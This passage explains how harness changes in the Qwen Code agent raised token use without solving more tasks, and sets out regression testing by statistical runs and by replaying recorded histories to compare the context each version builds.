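
Some of the jumps in token use followed specific changes to the harness. Version 0.1.5, which had rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model, used many more tokens than the version before it without solving more tasks. The paper gives the increase as 52% in one place and 139% in another, and its figures for some other versions also conflict, so the overall trend is more reliable than the size of any one jump.

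Every change behind these jumps had passed the project's automatic tests. Qwen Code had more than 300 of them, but none ran the agent on a benchmark or checked how many tokens it used. Ben Sghaier and colleagues recommend testing the agent's performance before each release, although they recognise that the cost may explain why the project didn't.

A test of this kind needs many runs to detect a small drop. If results vary randomly as much as they did in the Qwen Code study, a developer would need about 1,100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points. Fifty tasks with two runs each would give the same chance only if the drop were about ten points or more.

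A developer can often test a harness change without calling a model, by giving the old and new versions the same recorded history and comparing the requests they build. If the new version leaves out the result of step 12, the comparison shows it immediately. The recorded histories should include situations in which information tends to disappear, such as a session after a long break, a very long tool result or a history that has just passed the compaction threshold. If a model writes the summaries, the developer must call it several times on the same history, because it may keep a fact in one summary and omit it from the next. The comparison shows only what changed in the context, so the developer still needs replays to find out whether the change affects what the agent does.
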